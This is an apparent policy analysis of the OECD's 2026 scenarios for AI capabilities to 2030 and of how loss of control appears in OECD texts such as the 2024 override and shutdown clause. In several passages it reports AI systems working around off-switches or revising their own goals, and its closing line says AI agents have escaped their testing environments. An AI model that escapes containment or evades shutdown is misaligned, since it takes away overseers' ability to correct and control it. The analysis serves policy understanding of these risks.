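The main uncertainty is whether models will keep improving as they get larger. Since about 2010, developers have trained ever larger models on more data with more compute, and performance has improved so regularly that researchers call the pattern "scaling laws". Hobbs and colleagues point out that these are trends in past data, which could end. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost 15 times as much per unit of output as GPT-4o, yet users of a public comparison site did not prefer it. But such ratings can mislead. Users did not prefer GPT-5 either, although it scored 99.6% on a school mathematics competition where GPT-4o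 scored 42%.

Developers have also improved models by training them to reason step by step on problems whose answers a computer can check. The compute used for this training was growing about tenfold a year from a small base. Once it makes up most of a developer's training compute, perhaps in 2026, it can grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. The gains from this training also seem to carry over to other kinds of tasks less well than the gains from ordinary training.

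Hobbs and colleagues expect electricity to begin limiting the growth of training compute around 2030, and chips and data to do so at about the same time or slightly later. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and might need 6 gigawatts of power. All American data centres together used about 20 gigawatts when researchers made that estimate. Investors could lose patience before these limits take effect, since the cost of compute for a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024.

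AI could also help build its successors, which is the main reason to expect acceleration. As of October 2025, the evidence on this was mixed. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers completed 26% more tasks with AI assistants. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%, although they believed they were working faster.

### What AI does in each scenario

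| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What people still do | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do short, well-defined tasks, but are unreliable | Give detailed instructions, supply context and check results | Speed of airliners after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Finish well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days | Define each task and review important decisions | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
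| Progress continues | Do many professional digital tasks that take a person about a month | Set general directions and limits | Steady doubling of computer chips' power |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks | Collaborate "where necessary" | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

Suppose a hospital needs a new appointment system. If progress stalls, its programmers use AI to write small pieces of code, and they check each one. If progress slows, AI builds whole components from clear specifications. If progress continues, AI carries out most of the project within limits the managers set. If progress accelerates, AI might conclude that the hospital should organise its appointments differently, and change its own plan accordingly.

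Hobbs and colleagues also scored the scenarios on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators. Each scenario has two variants, in which some abilities advance more or less than the rest:

| Scenario or variant | Language | Social | Problem solving | Creativity | Meta-cognition | Learning | Vision | Manipulation | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stalls** (same as late 2024) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
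| Narrow tool | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Simple AI agents | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Slows** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Simple robots | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Socially limited AI | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Continues** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Forgetful AI | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Digital-only AI | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
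| **Accelerates** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AGI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Superintelligence | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | 5 | 5 |

The variants are useful because a single weakness can change what AI is good for. Forgetful AI can finish multi-step tasks but struggles to retain anything new, so it would be poorly suited to long projects. A narrow tool might prove theorems or support medical diagnoses but be unable to link several tasks into a larger plan.

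AGI differs from the main "accelerates" scenario only in that robots catch up. A *superintelligence* would exceed the most capable people at most or all tasks. It might think faster, work on a larger scale, or do kinds of intellectual work that no person can. Because the OECD's scales end at human level, a score above 5 doesn't show how far a system exceeds that level.

Hobbs and colleagues also label the changes as "from 2025", but the starting scores are the OECD's ratings from November 2024. They describe a stall as leaving AI much as it was in 2025, when it was already better than those scores suggest.

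### The arithmetic of task length

The numbers in the scenarios come mainly from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a task takes a human expert, not the AI.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, that length is 137 minutes, but its success rate varies widely among tasks of about that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always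 failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Hobbs and colleagues start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. If progress continues, the length doubles eight times in 56 months, which is roughly the time from October 2025 to mid-2030:

137 × 2^8 = 35,072 minutes, or about 24 days

The other scenarios change the doubling time. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, and the fifth is incomplete by mid-2030. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Hobbs and colleagues publish the figures in the last column of the table, and the other results follow from their assumptions.

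| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | Hours of human work | OECD's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1, then none | 4.6 | 4 hours |
| Slows | About 4.6 | About 57 | 2 days |
| Continues | 8 | 585 | 24 days |
| Accelerates | About 15 | About 90,000 | More than a month |

The OECD counts a day as 24 hours of work, so "24 days" is more than three months of full-time work and "2 days" is just over a week. An official who read them as ordinary working days would greatly underestimate what the AI can do in both scenarios.

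The result for acceleration is so large because the doubling times shrink towards zero. They add up to 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the formula gives tasks of infinite length in about August 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month, where they assume the measure breaks down. They call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show that this scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if it came only 3% faster.

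"Progress continues" also depends heavily on its seven-month doubling time, which is the average since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which Hobbs and colleagues used, mentions that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. At that rate, AI would pass the one-month limit in mid-2028 without any further acceleration. The scenario may therefore assume much slower progress than was occurring when Hobbs and colleagues were writing.

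A 50% success rate is too low for most real work. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's task length falls to 26 minutes, and eight doublings would bring it to about 111 hours, compared with 585 hours at 50%. Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated trends for six other kinds of task. The task length for computer use started at 1.8 minutes and doubled every four months, while the length for driving without human help started at 93 minutes and doubled every 20 months. METR had warned that much of the data outside software was weaker.

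Two errors in the calculations do not affect the overall picture. An annex gives GPT-5's task length as 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table, probably because someone misread 2 hours 17 minutes. Scientific reasoning reaches "1 month" if progress continues but "more than 1 month" if it slows, which cannot be right.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios because they think the uncertainties are too great. They conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". This is a low standard, because even an outcome with a 2% chance might be impossible to discount, and a government would prepare for it very differently from one with a 40% chance.

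The paper still contains hints about likelihood. The performance interviewees expected mostly matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. Some also considered acceleration or even superintelligence plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades. Hobbs and colleagues write that some useful new algorithms are likely by 2030, which counts against a stall. An official could reasonably have concluded that the two middle scenarios deserved the most attention.

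### Control in the fastest scenario

If progress accelerates, AI systems work by themselves towards "broad strategic goals that they can reflect upon and revise". This is close to what worries people about loss of control, since a system that can revise its goals might adopt ones that nobody wanted. Hobbs and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, or whether people could stop such a system. They describe how superintelligence might arise and what it could do, but not what would happen to everyone else.

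They could reply that the paper is about capabilities, and that equally capable systems might be well or badly controlled. The interviewees similarly described the amount of human involvement as partly a design choice. But the three slower scenarios do explain what people check and what limits they set, while the fastest scenario, where officials would most need that explanation, does not.

This omission is surprising given who worked on the paper. Hobbs had led the OECD's project on existential risks, and Russell and Bengio were available to discuss the subject. The OECD has not explained whether risk was outside the paper's scope from the start or was dropped during review.

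The British government's scenarios, which GO-Science published four months later, show that including control is feasible:

| | OECD, February 2026 | UK, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Four, with eight variants | Five, on three paths of AI progress |
| What varies | Mainly capabilities | Capabilities, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international co-operation |
| Slowest path | AI stays at about its 2025 level | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks |
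| Fastest path | AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Misalignment | Not discussed | A severe risk on the fastest path |
| Probabilities | None | None |

In the British exercise, "security" includes whether AI stays controllable and acts as intended. The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same slow progress in AI, but security measures contain most harms in the first and struggle to contain many in the second. This comparison shows that slower progress alone would not keep people safe. GO-Science also warns that, without government intervention, AI could cause "potentially even existential harms", and lists systems operating outside human control among the dangers that don't depend on dramatic advances.

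The British scenarios are gloomier partly because they deliberately leave out any action by the UK government, so that departments can test policies against them. They are also labelled "not a statement of policy", so their standing is not obviously higher than that of an OECD working paper.

GO-Science did not include a scenario in which progress stalls completely, and one of its main findings is that capabilities will continue to increase. It had later evidence, including METR's estimate that the best models could complete 12-hour tasks by February 2026.

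### The scenarios compared with December 2026

On task length, the stall scenario was out of date before the OECD published it. It assumes that AI levels off at tasks of 274 minutes. METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 290 minutes (4 hours 50 minutes), according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from 3 January. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the next version reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she considered this much too conservative.

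METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The OECD's two fastest scenarios imply tasks of only eight to nine hours for November 2026. A 40-hour week is more than four times that, and not far below the 57 hours that the "slows" scenario implies for mid-2030.

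These measurements are much less certain than the earlier ones. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable until it added longer tasks, and for some of those tasks it has only estimates of how long people would take. But even a third of the figure reported for November would be above the OECD's fastest curve.

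Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which weakens the case for treating every doubling as an equal step. However, this mainly makes earlier progress look less impressive, because the leading models had passed the easier range before Hobbs and colleagues began their extrapolation.

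In mathematics, AI can solve only some university-level problems if progress stalls, but reasons at the level of a researcher if progress slows. When Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, AI was improving quickly and did not seem to be nearing a plateau. It had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and its score on FrontierMath, a set of university-level problems, had risen from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

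Strength in mathematics would be compatible with at least one kind of stall, the "narrow tool" variant, which includes systems that prove theorems but remain poor at other things. However, a model that finishes a week's software work can evidently chain tasks together over long periods, which the systems in this variant can't do.

Judgement is still a weakness of AI models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The OECD's interviewees had predicted this pattern well, expecting fast progress where a computer can check the answer and slower progress elsewhere.

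Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports new evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

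Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A similar calculation using models from all developers gives a smaller speed-up of 1.4 times. Still, the estimate is more direct evidence for the "accelerates" scenario than the coding-assistant trials Hobbs and colleagues cited, which measured how fast programmers worked rather than how fast AI improved.

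Commentators disagree about what comes next. The most dramatic possibility is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI with little human help and each generation speeds up the next. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a simple extrapolation puts this less than a year away, and identifies no clear bottleneck. Hobbs and colleagues had listed several possible bottlenecks, including shortages of energy and of compute for experiments, and new ideas becoming harder to find. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

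A stall at the 2025 level is no longer credible. The "progress slows" scenario is hard to defend for software, where AI is already close to the level the scenario describes for 2030, but it may still prove right for robots, social skills and judgement. AI has advanced faster in software than even the "accelerates" scenario assumed, although there is no evidence yet that it matches people at nearly all cognitive work. The "digital-only" variant, with strong computer skills and weak robots, may be the closest match so far.

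AI could still stop improving. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that rapid progress might last until 2027 and then plateau. A government planning for a stall should therefore imagine AI staying at its December 2026 level, which would be far more disruptive than the stall in the OECD's paper.

### Use in the International AI Safety Report

The OECD says the scenarios "contributed empirical foresight to the safety assessment" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They thus reached readers concerned with the risks that the scenarios paper leaves out. The OECD does not specify which of the Safety Report's conclusions depend on the scenarios.

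Contributors to the Safety Report also influenced the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio, who chairs the report, and thank five members of its writing team for discussions and comments. The Safety Report's use of the scenarios shows that a prominent group of scientists found them helpful, but it is not an independent check on them.

The OECD added papers to the same series in May, September and October 2026 but does not appear to have revised the scenarios. Officials who use the scenarios still start from a model that can handle 137-minute tasks.

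## How far loss of control reached texts that governments approved

The OECD's scenarios for 2030 leave out how people would keep the most advanced systems under control. Governments had already dealt with part of that question in May 2024, when the OECD's Council revised its AI Recommendation and added a clause on overriding, repairing and shutting down AI systems. A report that went to ministers the month before gives the fear of losing control as the reason for the clause, though the clause doesn't contain the words "loss of control".

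### What the 2024 clause requires

In the revised text, the OECD calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people safely override, repair or retire an AI system if it might do undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". Digital Policy Alert compared the old and new versions and lists this among the 2024 additions.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and the system starts rejecting valid claims. An official overrides the system by approving a claim it rejected. The developer repairs it by correcting the fault. If the repair fails, the city decommissions the system, and to do so safely, the city must keep claimants' records and continue paying their benefits.

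The clause is in substance about loss of control, because overriding, repairing and decommissioning a system are almost exactly what people can no longer do once they have lost control of it. It is also broader than many warnings on the subject, since it covers narrow systems as well as AGI and applies to "undesired behaviour" even before any harm occurs.

The clause is much weaker on how to achieve this. In many neighbouring provisions the OECD tells "AI actors" what to do, but here it does not specify who should build the mechanisms. Elsewhere it calls on everyone who develops or runs AI to apply the principles according to their role, so a developer and its customer could each expect the other to provide the off-switch. The OECD also does not ask anyone to test the switch. This omission matters little for the housing system, which cannot interfere with a switch, but a more capable system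 might work around it, as Stuart Russell has long warned, and people would discover the failure only when they needed the switch.

It is also unclear how far the clause covers a system that becomes dangerous before release. The preceding clause applies to a system's "entire lifecycle", but the OECD's definition of that lifecycle puts the decision to retire a system in the phase when people operate and monitor it.

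The words "catastrophic", "existential" and "loss of control" do not appear in the Recommendation. Its examples of risks are harmful bias and risks to human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights and intellectual property. The revision strengthened the wording on human oversight. The 2019 version called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", while the new one calls for "capacity for human agency and oversight", including to guard against misuse and use outside a system's intended purpose.

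### The reason given to ministers

The Digital Policy Committee's required report to the Council on the Recommendation's first five years is dated 24 April 2024, nine days before ministers adopted the revision. In it, the OECD (2024) proposes the new clause in light of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it describes as a key topic at Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023 and at the coming summits in Korea and France.

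This passage is the clearest evidence that the fear of losing control influenced a standard governments adopted. It credits the summits with raising the subject and doesn't mention the OECD's own Expert Group, although the group had been meeting for nine months and had rated this risk. The specialists the OECD consulted in 2022 may have had an earlier influence, but the passage shows no sign of it.

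The reason then disappeared in stages. In the report's summary of its safety advice, the OECD recommends a way to retire harmful systems but does not mention control. The executive summary refers only to "potential harm or undesired behavior". In its background notes on the Recommendation, the OECD adds that the override should come "by human interaction", a phrase missing from the clause itself, but gives the purpose as "addressing safety concerns". In its news release of 3 May, the OECD (2024) summarised the challenges behind the whole revision as privacy, intellectual property, safety and information integrity. An official who read only the final text would have little reason to connect the clause with fears about superhuman AI.

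Governments' answers to a questionnaire suggest that few were pressing for more attention to loss of control. In December 2023 the OECD asked AIGO's delegates to pick the top five risks of generative AI from a list. Most chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and many also chose bias and risks to safety. Three countries added other risks, but none added loss of control.

These answers are thin evidence, however. The chart of risks is based on only seven respondents, so "most" could mean four. The matching chart of opportunities had 17, and 46 countries had signed up to the Recommendation by then. The question also asked about risks to "national and regional goals", which is an odd place to raise a system escaping its operators. Delegates did include aligning AI's objectives with human values among the most important policy priorities. As in the Expert Group's survey, alignment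 attracted support more easily than loss of control did.

### Official wording compared

The OECD came close to discussing loss of control again in its comments to the UN advisory body on AI in March 2024. The UN body had suggested that the world should eventually maintain an emergency response capacity, including "off-switches". The OECD replied that some of the risks its Expert Group was considering "may demand" such efforts, and that it could in time help formalise recommendations on them. It didn't specify which risks. AIGO's delegates had considered the comments, so they were evidently willing to let the OECD offer help with emergency measures for AI, provided the wording stayed general.

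Secretary-General Mathias Cormann did not raise loss of control in his speech at the AI Impact Summit in India on 20 February 2026, although the summit was the successor to the British one that had put the subject on ministers' agenda. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), he said that AI could raise labour productivity growth by up to one percentage point a year and that about 27% of employment was in the occupations at highest risk of automation. On safety, he reported that the media had covered an average of 324 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2025, up from 92 in 2022, and called for more secure and accurate AI agents. The speech lasted less than eight minutes, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks.

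The table lists the main texts from most to least authoritative.

| Text | Date | Standing | Wording on catastrophe or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised AI Recommendation | 3 May 2024 | Ministers adopted it in the Council; not binding | Override, repair or decommission; no mention of "catastrophic", "existential" or "loss of control" |
| Report to ministers on the Recommendation | 24 April 2024 | A committee of governments sent it to the Council | "humans losing control over AI systems" |
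| Comments to the UN advisory body | March 2024 | AIGO and the Secretariat prepared them | Some risks "may demand" emergency measures; none of the three terms |
| Summary of the report on future AI risks | November 2024 | Web summary of a policy paper | "possible catastrophic consequences" of misalignment |
| Secretary-General's speech in India | 20 February 2026 | Commits no government | Incidents, jobs and the security of agents |
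| Scenarios to 2030 | 3 February 2026 | Views of six authors | Describes superintelligence, but not whether people could stop it |
| Post announcing the Expert Group | July 2023 | Views of three co-chairs | "extinction-level risk"; "Inability to control superhuman intelligence" |

The strongest language about loss of control appears in the text with the least authority. The report to ministers is the exception. It cited loss of control to justify a clause, but the clause itself does not contain the phrase.

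### What happened to the Expert Group's proposals

In late June 2024, nearly two months after the revision, the Expert Group's co-chairs suggested topics for its second year. One was to examine areas where members disagreed, so that policymakers would understand the different positions. The OECD's example is the debate over "loss of control". The plan was modest, since the group could have explained both sides without deciding who was right.

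Members kept returning to AGI in their discussions. Those who wanted a separate project on it pointed out that AI companies were openly trying to build it, and that governments needed help to understand the argument. Others doubted that AGI was a coherent concept or noted that it had no agreed definition. One member said that large technology companies often drove discussion of AGI to attract funding, and that narrower systems could still pose tremendous challenges. Another wanted the group to start from the risks with the best evidence.

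The point about funding is a reason to distrust some predictions, but it does not affect whether a system could escape control. The point about narrow systems is stronger, and it supports studying loss of control separately from AGI. Several members had proposed studying control as part of AGI, which probably made the work on control harder to start, since anyone who thought AGI was a distraction had grounds to object to both.

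By November the list no longer included the dispute over loss of control. Yuko Harayama, who heads GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo, presented three proposed projects for 2025. The first would analyse and classify agentic AI systems, a topic that had already come up in June. The second would look for red lines in high-risk industries, and the third would collect tools and good practices for building safety into AI from the start. GPAI's member governments were reviewing the proposals.

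Members liked the topics but preferred to work on scenarios. According to the OECD, they wanted the scenarios to cover the full range of developments, not only risks or only benefits. They also mentioned that language models with plug-ins can affect the outside world unpredictably even if they don't meet a strict definition of an agent.

| Idea | Raised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain both sides of the dispute over loss of control | June 2024 | The OECD does not appear to have published this |
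| Study risk thresholds | June 2024 | Survey and consultation, with a white paper in August 2025 |
| Agentic AI | June 2024, and again as a project in November | Working paper on definitions in February 2026; classification still to come |
| Red lines in high-risk industries | November 2024 | The group preferred scenarios |
| Safety by design | November 2024 | Unclear |
| Scenarios of AI capabilities | November 2024 | Working paper in February 2026 |
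| Scenarios for particular sectors | November 2024 | Unclear |

Neither the scenarios nor the paper on agents explains the dispute over control, though both were natural places to do so. The group met in March 2025 and later reviewed the draft scenarios. It is unclear whether the group still meets.

### An economic mandate and its audience

The simplest explanation for the mild wording is that the OECD is an economic organisation. When a member of the Expert Group asked for more on national security in June 2024, the Secretariat answered that defence was outside the OECD's remit, which limited what it could recommend. That excludes much of the debate on AI weapons, but the OECD could still work on loss of control of a commercial product, and it already has a nuclear agency and a standard on critical risks.

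The OECD's mandate explains its emphasis better than it explains complete silence. In 2022 the OECD's cross-directorate project on the subject had "existential risks" in its title. The equivalent project for 2025–26 is called "Thriving with AI: Empowering Economies, Societies and Citizens" and includes studies of productivity and growth.

The organisations that follow the OECD's work closely mostly reinforce this emphasis. Business at OECD's *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out nine priority areas for the OECD: innovation, trade, the public sector, small firms, finance, work, education, healthcare and agriculture. None is about the most advanced models or catastrophic risk. Business at OECD worries mainly that distrust slows adoption, and cites a survey of 48,000 people in which 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. It wants rules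 that match the level of risk, so that firms can avoid "unnecessary measures".

Businesses can still support the override clause, since a bank that buys an AI agent has good reason to want a working off-switch. But companies that mostly use AI rather than develop it have less reason to ask the OECD about dangers that arise in a developer's laboratory. Business at OECD's examples of AI-specific threats are attacks on firms, such as stolen models and corrupted training data.

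Parliamentarians have also concentrated on the economy. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, debates the OECD's work with members of parliament from other OECD countries. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), written for the next debate, reviews the effects of AI on jobs, skills and inequality. Its overview of the OECD's AI work covers the incident monitor and the Capability Indicators but leaves out the Expert Group and the thresholds survey.

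The rapporteur and the OECD choose the topic together, and Karamanli settled on the future of work at a meeting with Cormann and his staff in July 2025. The draft resolution's focus on work therefore does not show that the parliamentarians considered loss of control and dismissed it. The draft does deal with human control on a smaller scale, through overrides that protect one person from one decision. Workers should be able to "understand, question, correct, or disregard" an AI system's recommendations, and no employer should dismiss someone solely on a machine's decision. The draft also includes a request for new OECD indicators on regional divides and workers' involvement, which would draw more of the OECD's effort towards employment.

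### Consensus, overlap and disagreement

The need for consensus better explains the Recommendation's wording. By May 2024 it had 47 adherents, including the EU, and a phrase such as "undesired behaviour" suits a government worried about faulty benefit decisions as well as one worried about runaway AI. Similarly, in June 2024 the Expert Group's co-chairs suggested that the group use formal OECD publications where views were "aligned" and members fully supported the work, and blog posts or working papers for exploratory ideas. Under this arrangement, a disputed risk, however serious, ends up in a text with little authority.

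But governments can agree on stronger language. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, countries including the United States, China, Japan and Germany acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned "unintended issues of control". Fewer than half of the OECD's members signed, so the Council would have had to persuade the rest. A standard that countries are expected to carry out may also attract closer scrutiny than a summit declaration.

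The OECD was cautious partly because it did not want to duplicate the work of others. It told the UN body that horizon scanning should complement the AI safety summits and the *International AI Safety Report*. In June 2024 Expert Group members warned that avoiding overlap would become harder as more countries set up AI safety institutes. Avoiding duplication is a sensible reason for the OECD not to test models itself, but a much weaker reason to leave loss of control out of a Recommendation, because the institutes do not write standards for governments.

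Experts also disagree about the risk itself. At the November 2024 meeting, Yoshua Bengio and a colleague presented the draft of the safety report and attributed the disagreement over some risks mainly to different expectations of how fast AI would advance. The Delphi study's experts still differed sharply over misalignment in late 2025, although the rapid progress since the meeting should have brought experts closer together if that explanation is right. Disagreement is a good reason to avoid giving a single probability, but an organisation can still name the risk, and the OECD's ten priority risks include others that experts dispute.

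Consensus probably did most to shape the Recommendation, while the wish to avoid overlap and the quarrel over AGI had more influence on the Expert Group's choice of projects. The Digital Policy Committee must report on the Recommendation again by May 2029. The Council can act sooner, as it did in November 2023 when it changed the definition of an AI system. Delegates would have more evidence than they did in 2024, because AI agents from several companies have since escaped their testing environments.
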